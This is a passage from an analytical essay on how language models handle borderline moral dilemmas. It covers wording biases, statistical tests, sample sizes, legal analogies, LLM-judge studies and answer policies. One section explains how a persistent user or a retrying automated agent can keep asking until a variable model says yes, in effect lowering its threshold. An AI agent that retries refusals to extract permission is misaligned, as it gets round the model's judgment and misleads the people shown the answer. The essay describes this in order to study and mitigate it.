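The evidence is against neutrality as a general explanation for why a model says no twice. Nearly all of the dilemmas were close to a tie for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both run without reasoning, so the two models had equal opportunity to take neither side. Yet Sonnet's lean toward the word "no" was 0.70, while GPT-5.4 mini's was 0.03. Huang concedes, however, that yes-or-no answers can't fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency.

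### The shift and the width

The logistic curve that Huang fits includes a shift, m, for the effect of wording:

p = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model endorses the act, and s is again the width of the transition. One wording adds m to the stance, and the mirrored wording subtracts m.

Suppose m is 0.1 and s is 0.15. At the tie, where θ = 0, one wording gives a yes-rate of σ(0.67), or 66 percent, and the other gives 34 percent. At θ = 0.6, the rates are 99 and 97 percent. The wording shifts the stance by the same amount in both cases, but far from the tie this barely changes the yes-rate, which is already near 0 or 100 percent. Huang found the same pattern in the data, with the largest wording effects near a model's tie and small ones far from it.

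The fitted values of s ran from 0.03 to 0.95. At 0.03, the yes-rate climbs from 10 to 90 percent while the stance score rises by only 0.13. At 0.95, the yes-rate is just 74 percent even for an act with the highest possible stance score. This range is too wide to ignore, although the extremes are rough because Huang's fit can't estimate s precisely when a model's answers are nearly all the same.

Every configuration ran at temperature one, so temperature can't explain the differences between them. Huang also checked two open models whose answer probabilities are visible. Their sampled answers followed those probabilities as a temperature of about one predicts (the fits were 1.00 and 0.90), yet s was 0.27 to 0.30 and roughly halved when the models reasoned first. So s describes how sharply a verdict depends on the model's own ratings, and it is the closest thing in this literature to a measure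 of how blurred a model's threshold is.

The fitted curve predicts averages better than single cases. Huang used Haiku 4.5's m and s to predict its answers to ten new dilemmas. The predicted average lean toward "no" was 0.44 and the observed lean was 0.49, but the correlation between predicted and observed effects for individual dilemmas was only 0.20. A fitted curve therefore isn't enough to establish that a particular dilemma is borderline for a model.

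A wording bias is hard to tell from a response to vagueness, because a model with a sharp threshold and a wording bias also flips its verdicts mostly near that threshold. Either one could explain the flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found on conflicts where models were already divided.

Models can also be inconsistent when they judge close cases that aren't moral. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models compare answers to ordinary user questions, and found about 200 percent more inconsistency when the answers were close in quality. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

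### Forty lives or four hundred

In the running example, it is convenient to measure the number saved on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where going from 40 to 400 is as large a step as going from 400 to 4,000. Let the width s be 0.3 on that scale. Under one wording the model's threshold is 40 lives, and under another it is 400. The probability of a yes is then

p(n) = σ((log₁₀ n − log₁₀ t)/0.3)

with t = 40 or t = 400. The midpoint on this scale is about 126 lives, which is half a unit above the lower threshold and half a unit below the higher one. Dividing 0.5 by 0.3 gives 1.67, so the two yes-rates are σ(1.67) and σ(−1.67), or about 84 and 16 percent.

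| People saved | Threshold at 40 | Threshold at 400 | Both wordings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | under 1% | 6% |
| 40 | 50% | 3% | 27% |
| 126 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 400 | 97% | 50% | 73% |
| 1,600 | over 99% | 88% | 94% |

Under either wording alone, the model has a fairly clear tendency at 126 lives, but an evaluator who pools the two wordings and looks only at the last column would conclude that this is the model's most evenly divided case. The pooled figures also look like an ordinary response curve. A single logistic curve centred on 126 with a width of 0.45 fits them all to within about two percentage points, so the evaluator would report one threshold with a broad blur instead of two thresholds with narrower blurs.

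Comparing pairs of runs shows that the overall yes-rate mixes two different rates, one for each wording. At 126 lives, two independent runs disagree 27 percent of the time when they use the same wording and 73 percent of the time when they use different wordings. Both figures would be 50 percent if the yes-rate were 50 percent under each wording.

### Four tests

A model that responds to vagueness should give stable verdicts in clear cases, which are far from the threshold. A model that instead answers at random in a tenth of its runs, whatever the number, would approve killing one person to save one other about 5 percent of the time, and reject killing one to save a billion equally often. The cases have to be very clear for this difference to show. In the example above, the wording with its threshold at 40 still produces a yes at five lives in about 5 percent of runs, the same rate as the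 random answers, but at one life the rate drops to 0.5 percent. Testing clear cases detects general unreliability but not a wording bias, which barely changes the verdicts in those cases.

The evaluator should fit a separate curve for each wording and compare the thresholds. An indeterminist may regard 40 and 400 as equally admissible thresholds, but vagueness doesn't explain why swapping the order of two words in the prompt should move the model from one to the other. The rewordings must keep the question the same. "Would you kill one to save 126?" is about conduct, and a model could answer it differently from "Is it permissible?" without any bias. Huang varied the questions and kept the stories fixed, so an evaluator would also need to vary the description of the case.

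To see whether a model keeps to one threshold or draws each verdict independently, the evaluator can have it judge the whole series in one session. The numbers should come in random order, because a model given them in ascending order could avoid most reversals by repeating its last answer. Feng and colleagues score a ranking's consistency by the smallest number of judgments that would have to change to make it coherent, and the evaluator can score these verdicts the same way. If the verdicts, sorted from the lowest number to the highest, are no, yes, no, yes, yes, one change is enough to make them fit a single threshold.

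A model with a wording bias can pass this test if the wording never varies, so mixing wordings within the session makes the test harder to pass. In the example, answering yes at 100 under the first wording and no at 200 under the second would be an order reversal, which independent draws would produce 58 percent of the time. Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model has its earlier answers in context and may be matching them.

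The evaluator can ask for graded ratings of killing and of refusing, in separate sessions, and find the number of lives at which the stance score crosses zero. This can reveal a bias that all the yes-or-no forms share, which comparing those forms with one another would miss. But the crossing may not match the threshold for "permissible". If killing becomes permissible before it becomes the better option, a model could properly start saying yes while it still rates refusing higher. A steady gap between the crossing and the point where the model starts saying yes therefore doesn't prove bias, but a gap that changes with the wording is evidence against the verdicts.

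The ratings themselves need checking. One of Huang's open models, Nemotron, rated nearly every dilemma close to the middle of the scale, so its scores looked moderately consistent but carried little information about any dilemma. In a graded series, ratings that don't rise with the number saved can't help an evaluator tell vagueness from noise or wording effects. Huang also collected free-form answers, and 97.5 percent of them committed to one course of action. This is poor evidence that the models treated no cases as borderline, because at least one of the prompts told them they had to decide.

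| Test | Response to vagueness | Random errors everywhere | Wording bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | Stable | Occasional flips | Stable |
| Threshold under rewording | Stays put | Stays put | Moves |
| Order within a session | Kept | Broken, even far from the threshold | Kept until the wording changes |
| Gap between ratings and verdicts | Steady | Steady on average | Changes with the wording |

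Real models can have all three problems at once, so a failed test doesn't rule out vagueness as part of the explanation.

### How many runs at each step

These comparisons need more runs than most studies make. Suppose the yes-rate at one step is 50 percent under one wording and 70 percent under another. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the standard formula gives

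N = (1.96 √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / 0.2² ≈ 93

runs for each wording. Raising the chance of detection to 90 percent takes about 124. If the evaluator only wants to know whether a single rate differs from an exact 50 percent, 47 runs are enough. The hundred runs per wording at each level in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* just meet the standard for comparing two wordings.

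Huang ran each exact question at most eight times. With eight runs, a model with a yes-rate of 50 percent gives six or more yeses 14 percent of the time, and a model with a yes-rate of 70 percent gives four or fewer 19 percent of the time. The study can still estimate average effects because it combines hundreds of question forms and many dilemmas, but eight runs give only a rough estimate of the yes-rate for one dilemma under one wording.

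Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect. About ten runs of each wording would usually reveal the gap between 84 and 16 percent at 126 lives. An evaluator can sensibly start with many wordings and few runs of each, then use larger samples for the steps near the threshold. A full series of eight steps and four wordings, with 93 runs of each combination, takes 2,976 runs. Fitting a curve to the whole series reduces the number needed at each step, if the curve has the right shape. For the clear cases, an evaluator who sees no errors in 60 runs can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. The same confidence that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without an error.

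The evaluator should also run the different wordings over the same days. When Huang repeated identical questions two to four weeks later, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 percent of the time and Haiku 4.5 97.5 percent. Luna gave the same answer only 85.6 percent of the time after three to fourteen days, although its average stance hardly changed. An evaluator who gave Luna one wording in the first week and another in the second could easily mistake this run-to-run variation for an effect of the wording.

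### What the answers cannot settle

Suppose a model passes every test. It is stable on clear cases, its threshold stays near 126 lives under every wording, it keeps the series in order, and its ratings agree with its verdicts. A response to vagueness would produce the remaining flips at 126, but so would uncertainty about where a hidden line falls or which moral theory is true, or imitation of writers who are firmly divided at 126.

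Asking the model why its verdicts vary doesn't settle whether the cause is vagueness, noise or wording. If it replies that the case is borderline, that reply can also shift with the wording, so an evaluator would have to put it through the same tests. Even a stable reply might only repeat what philosophers have written about such cases.

No pattern of answers can show whether the moral question has a determinate answer, because epistemicists and indeterminists expect the same hesitation at 126. The tests also don't show that the threshold is reasonable. A model could pass all four with a threshold of three lives, a number at which a threshold deontologist like Moore would say the killing is plainly wrong.

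## Should a model answer borderline cases uniformly, variably or not at all?

Suppose an evaluator has ruled out noise and wording effects, and a model still approves killing one person to save 400 others in 30 percent of sessions. Its developer can leave the variation, train the model to give the same verdict every time, or have it answer something other than yes or no. Williams's rule for a single choice allows either verdict, and on most of the theories above, a verdict in one session doesn't commit the model to the same verdict in the next. The main objections to variation therefore concern its effects on the people who ask.

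### Asking until the answer is yes

If two people ask the model about identical cases, one may get a yes and the other a no. Nobody can give them a reason for the difference, because it came from a random draw. Variation also makes planning difficult, because a hospital that wanted to follow the model's advice could not tell its staff beforehand what the advice would be.

Variation rewards persistence too. With a 30 percent chance of a yes in each new session, the chance of at least one yes in five sessions is

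1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Someone who wants permission can keep asking until they get a yes, then show others only that answer. A person who accepts the first answer gets a yes 30 percent of the time, so the model is most permissive towards the most persistent users. An automated agent that retries after every refusal would have the same advantage, even if nobody intended it.

Asking repeatedly in effect lowers the threshold. Suppose a response curve has its even point at 50 lives and a width of 10. If someone asks five times, the number of lives at which they have an even chance of getting at least one yes drops from 50 to about 31. At ten lives, their chance of getting a yes rises from about 2 percent to 9 percent. If the width is only 2, the even point drops only to 46.

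Training the model to give the same verdict whenever it is asked the same question removes a persistent user's advantage only if the verdict also stays the same when the question is reworded. Otherwise the user can rephrase the question until the answer changes.

### A skateboard in the park

Courts also have to decide borderline cases, and legal philosophers disagree about how much freedom this gives a judge. In *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, Silk (2019) discusses H. L. A. Hart's example of an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose a judge has to decide whether the ban covers skateboards. The philosopher Scott Soames holds that the rules of language leave "vehicle" undefined for such cases, so the judge may decide either way and should look to the purpose of the law. On this view, the judge should allow skateboards if the council wanted less pollution, and ban them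 if it wanted less crowded paths. Soames sees this as a benefit of vague laws, because legislators can leave hard cases to someone who will know more about them.

Soames argues that epistemicists cannot explain this benefit, because if "vehicle" already has a hidden boundary, the judge should give skateboards the status they probably have, regardless of what the council wanted. Silk replies that the council's purpose may be one of the facts about usage that fix the boundary, and so may be evidence of where it is. An epistemicist could also accept a legal principle that lets the judge decide either way. And someone who thinks ordinary conversation leaves the boundary of "vehicle" open can still require judges to act as if the law had set one. Silk concludes that a theory of vague language does not settle how much discretion judges have. The same seems true of models, since a theory of what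 "permissible" means doesn't determine how an adviser should treat many different people.

The next skateboarder has a claim that the first one lacked, because later courts should follow a decision once it sets a precedent. Soames and the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott describe such a decision as making new law, while Silk suggests that it may only change which meaning the word has. On either view, judges largely lose their freedom after the first case.

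Endicott also worries that borderline cases threaten the rule of law, because law should guide people's conduct and in these cases it gives the judge no guidance. Silk thinks the threat is the same whichever theory of vagueness is true. If decisions look arbitrary, people may lose trust in the courts and stop adjusting their behaviour to what judges decide, and learning that the law had a definite but unknowable answer would do little to reassure them.

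A model's verdict is usually only advice, so its users have a weaker claim to equal treatment than people in court. The claim is much stronger when an institution acts on the verdict, for example to grade an exam or remove a post. Courts publish their reasons and can look up their earlier decisions, but a model in a new session has no precedent to follow unless someone supplies one.

### One line for millions of people

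A model that always gave the same verdict would treat its users alike, but it would also apply one debatable answer to all of them. If one human adviser thinks that 400 lives are enough, the next may disagree. Millions of people consulting the same model would not get that second opinion.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that models often give only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people usually settle its meaning. They use "ambiguity" broadly, to include vagueness. People and institutions settle open questions too, but the researchers see three differences. Models are cheap to use and always available, so any tendency they have affects many decisions. Users often treat a model's answer as final, but might treat a person's as one opinion to consider. And courts and medical bodies,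 unlike models, usually give reasons that others can trace and challenge on appeal.

One example is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books prohibited by a new law because they contained "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case. A yes or no answer hides that it was hard to classify, and the district may have needed a short explanation of the reasons for and against counting it.

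Agreement between models can hide reasonable disagreement among people. In an experiment that Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss, several models applied principles from an Anthropic constitution to the same scenarios, and in 85 percent of them disagreed about what counted as humanity's benefit. The experimenters treated this as inconsistency and proposed ways to reduce it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement reflected a question on which reasonable people differ. They argue that agreement among all the models might have been more troubling, because it would have looked like a consensus.

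Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often these harms occur. It also does little to support random variation, which gives different users different answers but still gives each user one unqualified verdict. They object to hiding that the question was open. A model could avoid this objection and still give every user the same answer, if that answer explained that the case was borderline and why.

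### Where the grading rules are silent

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues compared how consistently people and models decide cases that the rules leave open. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers, using the same questions, official answers and grading rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among a panel of three leading models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro).

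Nearly all the gap came from three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the legal code. The rules don't specify whether such reasoning is "unusable", which earns at most 1 mark out of 10, or "good", which earns 7 or 8. One examiner gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2. The other two gave them between 6 and 8, and the panel of models between 5.5 and 7. Without these essays, agreement was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the three models.

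Twenty-two of the 26 models gave the disputed essays average marks in or near the lenient examiners' range. Three fell between the two readings. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, averaging 2.33, but it did not consistently mark within the strict range.

The models are fairer to candidates in one respect, because the mark depends less on which grader gives it. On one of the disputed essays, the choice of examiner changed the mark by seven points out of ten, while the choice among the three leading models changed it by half a point. But the models resolved an open question in nearly the same way each time, so someone who saw only their marks would not know that a qualified examiner reads the rules differently. Developers may increase this uniformity if they choose model graders by their agreement with a panel of people, because a model that applied the minority's reading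 would score badly.

The evidence is thin because it depends on three essays and one dissenting examiner. The 95 percent confidence interval for the examiners' agreement runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The strict and lenient marks are so far apart that the dispute looks more like a disagreement between two readings of the rules than a case of vagueness. The result still shows that close agreement among models is weak evidence that a question has a clear answer.

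### Marking every reasonable answer

A rater who must choose one answer cannot report that two are reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare this forced choice with letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a rater can then select yes, no or both. Adding a "Maybe" option to the forced choice gives the same information if raters always choose it when they find both answers reasonable.

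The running example shows that forcing a choice can hide agreement between a model and people. Suppose that, of 100 people who judge whether one person may be killed to save 400, 20 find only yes reasonable, 30 find only no reasonable, and 50 find both reasonable. When the last group has to choose, four in five say no, so the total is 20 + 10 = 30 percent yes. Suppose also that a model's runs divide in the same proportions, but it answers yes in four out of five of the runs where both answers seem reasonable. Its total is 20 + 40 = 60 percent yes. The model and the people differ only in how they choose when they find both answers reasonable, but an evaluator who compared only the totals would conclude that the model approves of the killing far more readily than people do.

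Guerdan and colleagues separate this effect from raters' careless errors and from real differences in how raters interpret the question. They tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. Using the usual validation method, they selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one they selected after allowing for questions with several reasonable answers. Judging toxicity is different from judging permissibility, but both involve borderline cases.

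Theories of vagueness differ on what a rater should mark at 400. Raffman's theory supports marking both answers, because it counts several stopping places as equally correct. An epistemicist thinks one answer is false, but can accept that both are reasonable given what anyone can know. A gap theorist who accepts only true answers would mark neither, and would need another option.

### What to answer at 400

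Besides varying between yes and no, a model could follow any of six policies:

| Policy | Response at 400 | Theory that most directly supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated line | Yes or no, according to a published number | Indeterminism, if people may settle open cases by convention |
| Recorded decision | The first verdict, repeated from then on | Williams's account of binding choices |
| Graded answer | A figure such as 0.3 | Degrees of truth, or epistemicism if the figure is a credence |
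| "Borderline" | Neither yes nor no | The gap view, and other forms of indeterminism |
| Referral | A person decides | Soames's view that vague rules leave cases to later judgment |
| Cautious option | Advice not to kill | Epistemicism, if a wrong yes is worse than a wrong no |

A **stipulated line** is the most predictable policy. If a developer announced that the model would approve the killing at 500 lives or more, asking five times would gain nothing. An epistemicist could accept the line for its convenience while thinking that it is almost certainly in the wrong place. But Constantinescu's objection to settling moral questions by stipulation seems even stronger when a company stipulates the answer for people who never agreed to it. A sharp line may also discourage thought. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues that some vagueness keeps people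 attentive. Part of her evidence is that removing some street signs and markings can make drivers slow down and have fewer accidents.

With a **recorded decision**, the model can choose either verdict the first time someone asks about a borderline case, but must give everyone afterwards the same one. How much the first verdict settles depends on which case comes first. If the admissible thresholds run from 101 to 1,100 lives and the first verdict is a yes at 150, the answer for every larger number is also yes, and only the numbers from 101 to 149 remain open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that an early interpretation can become a default that is difficult to reopen. Courts limit this danger by deciding cases narrowly, or by declining to decide until public debate has matured. A model's record would need similar limits, and someone with the authority to overrule it.

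A **graded answer** avoids any jump between neighbouring cases. For example, 400 lives might get 0.300 and 401 lives 0.301. But these figures are more precise than anyone can justify, and a user could easily mistake a degree of truth for a probability. The user also has to turn the figure into a decision, which leaves them to choose where to draw the line.

In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr (2003) explains why the answer "borderline" can be more informative than yes or no. Suppose you can see that a glass is between 60 and 70 percent full, and someone who can't see it asks whether it is "pretty full". If you say yes, they will think it is probably fuller than it is, and if you say no, they will think it is emptier. You can avoid misleading them by saying it is a borderline case, or that the glass is about two-thirds full. Silence is worse, because they may think you didn't hear the question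 or don't want to help.

"I don't know" would also mislead them, since it suggests that you can't see the glass properly. It would be the right answer if they had asked whether the glass was at least 65 percent full. An epistemicist would disagree about the first question, since they think you are ignorant in both cases. For the killing, Dorr's explanation suggests that a flat yes at 400 would make the case for killing seem stronger than it is. The user already knows the number, so stating it would not help, but the model could list the considerations on each side. A bare refusal to answer would resemble silence, and might leave the user thinking that the subject was forbidden.

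**Referral** can make use of a model's flips. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an online content moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts conflict, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it to the policy's writers, who can then clarify the text. Some conflicts may come from a wording bias instead of vagueness, and these waste some of the writers' time. A more serious weakness is that the system misses borderline cases on which the model is consistent. If the Thai Bar Council had used disagreement among the three leading models as its signal, it would probably have missed the disputed essays, which those models gave marks of 5.5 to 7. Referral also passes the problem to people who may be as divided as the examiners were, though it can at least make someone answerable for the decision.

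The case for the cautious option, refusing to kill, is strongest if killing is never morally required, because refusing is then clearly permissible. If killing becomes mandatory when it would save enough lives, calling refusal cautious already favours one answer to the moral question. Many models also favour the word "no" regardless of what it means, so a developer who wants a cautious model should check that it still refuses to kill when the question is worded so that refusing means answering "yes".

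### Where does "borderline" begin?

Several of these policies require a model to recognise borderline cases, but the boundary between clear and borderline cases is also blurred. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. *Higher-Order Vagueness* (Bolton, 2018) shows how the sorites paradox returns for "determinate heap" after a theorist has solved it for "heap". In the running example, killing one person to save five is clearly impermissible. If saving one more life never turns a clear case into a borderline one, then killing one person to save a billion is also clearly impermissible.

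A model that answers "no", "borderline" or "yes" has two thresholds instead of one, and its answers can flip at both. Adding categories for cases on the border of "borderline" doesn't help, because each round of additions splits every blurred boundary in two, making four boundaries, then eight. The philosopher Susanne Bobzien defends a view that stops at three categories, but Bolton argues that this view is neither plausible nor consistent.

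Bolton's own account provides a partial reply. Bolton holds that a word is vague only if competent speakers can disagree about when to apply it, when to deny it and when to give some other response. Disagreement about where "borderline" begins is then part of what makes the word vague, and Bolton concludes that no theory of the meaning of vague words can be strictly correct. If so, there is no exact point at which a model ought to start answering "borderline". A developer could choose the point where flips between answers do the least harm.

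Flips between neighbouring categories usually do less harm than flips between yes and no. Suppose a user treats "borderline" as a reason not to kill. Near 101 lives, the model may alternate between "no" and "borderline", but the user refuses to kill either way. At 400 lives the answer is reliably "borderline", so asking five times no longer produces a yes. Near 1,100, a flip between "borderline" and "yes" can still change what the user does, but killing to save that many is permissible on almost every sharpening.

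Answering that a case is borderline fails when the user treats "borderline" as permission. The harmful flips are then those near 101 lives, where almost every sharpening forbids the killing, and a user who keeps asking can again get the answer they want. The model can reduce this risk by adding what it would advise and why. A graded answer avoids the extra thresholds at the edges of the borderline range, although the user still needs a threshold to make a decision. A published cutoff also avoids them, as long as nobody disputes how many people the killing would save.

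### Fixed rules and judgment in developers' guidance

Developers face a similar choice between predictable rules and case-by-case judgment when they write general guidance for their models. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), clear rules make a model more predictable and violations easier to identify, but rigid rules can work badly in situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic therefore prefers judgment, except for some especially high-stakes behaviours that its model should never engage in, which it prohibits with fixed rules called "hard constraints".

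OpenAI also combines the two. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which accompanied the revision of October 2026, explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the "red-line" principles unchanged. Below these principles are several levels of authority. Only the Spec can issue instructions at the highest level, users can override some lower-level principles, and context can override the weakest guidelines.

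Hard constraints and red lines have much the same advantages as a stipulated threshold, and both companies limit them to matters where they think a wrong judgment would have especially serious consequences. A user who asks whether one person may be killed to save 400 is asking for an opinion, so the question is probably left to the model's judgment, where its verdict can vary more.

In the revised Spec, OpenAI also wants models to be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This favours telling the user that a case is borderline over giving a flat verdict, though Dorr would object to calling such a case uncertain. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already support the answers to many of the Spec's new examples, so the examples do not teach a model how to handle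 difficult cases. They are more like the easy case of killing one person to save five than the harder case of killing one to save 400.
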